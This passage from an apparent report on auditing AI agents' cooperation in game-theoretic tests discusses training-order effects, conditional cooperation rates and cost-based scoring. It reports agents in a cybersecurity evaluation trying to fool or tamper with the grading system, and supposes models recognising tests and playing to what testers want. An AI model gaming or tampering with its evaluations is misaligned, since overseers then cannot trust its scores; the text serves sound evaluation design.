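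A model may also recognise a famous game. Llama-3-8B defected in a game labelled as the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated about half the time, with large differences between runs, when the prompt presented the same payoffs and actions as an unnamed task. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that it was responding to the familiar game rather than working out its best move.

More capable agents may pay attention to the test itself. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which agents were supposed to solve cybersecurity tasks. Investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

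If every copy recognises that it is being tested and plays the way it thinks the tester wants, their scores will converge and the audit will miss a real order effect. If one order has made copies better at spotting tests, the audit may find a difference that has nothing to do with trust. Auditors can partly address both problems by putting the same payoffs into a realistic task, such as two agents deciding how much of a shared computing budget to use, and comparing the results with those from the bare game. If copies differ in only one of the two settings, that difference needs a closer look.

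### When less cooperation is better

Lower average cooperation after one training order is not necessarily a problem. Suppose half the test partners always cooperate and half always defect. Copies trained in one order cooperate with 80% of the cooperators and 20% of the defectors, averaging 50%. Copies trained in the other order also cooperate with 80% of the cooperators but with none of the defectors, averaging 40%. The second group is less cooperative overall but harder to exploit, and it treats cooperative partners just as well.

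Reporting an agent's cooperation rate after its opponent cooperates separately from its rate after a defection shows how it responds to the opponent's behavior. In the survey, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5% of the time after a defection. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14% of the time after cooperation and 22% after a defection, so an opponent could earn more cooperation from it by defecting.

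*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) scores models by the expected cost of their choices, not by how much they trust. In one scenario, a model planning a delivery can reserve two routes as a precaution or rely on an adviser whose quality is uncertain. On the first job, reserving both routes has a slightly lower expected cost, 1.84 compared with 1.86. Over all three jobs, however, relying on the adviser has the lower expected cost, 8.68 compared with 9.28, because doing so on the first job reveals information that helps the model with the later ones. In another scenario, caution might be the better choice.

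An audit could score choices in the same way, by their consequences for the agent, its partners and anyone else affected. Outsiders matter because players can cooperate at outsiders' expense, as they did by fixing prices in Fonseca and Normann's markets.
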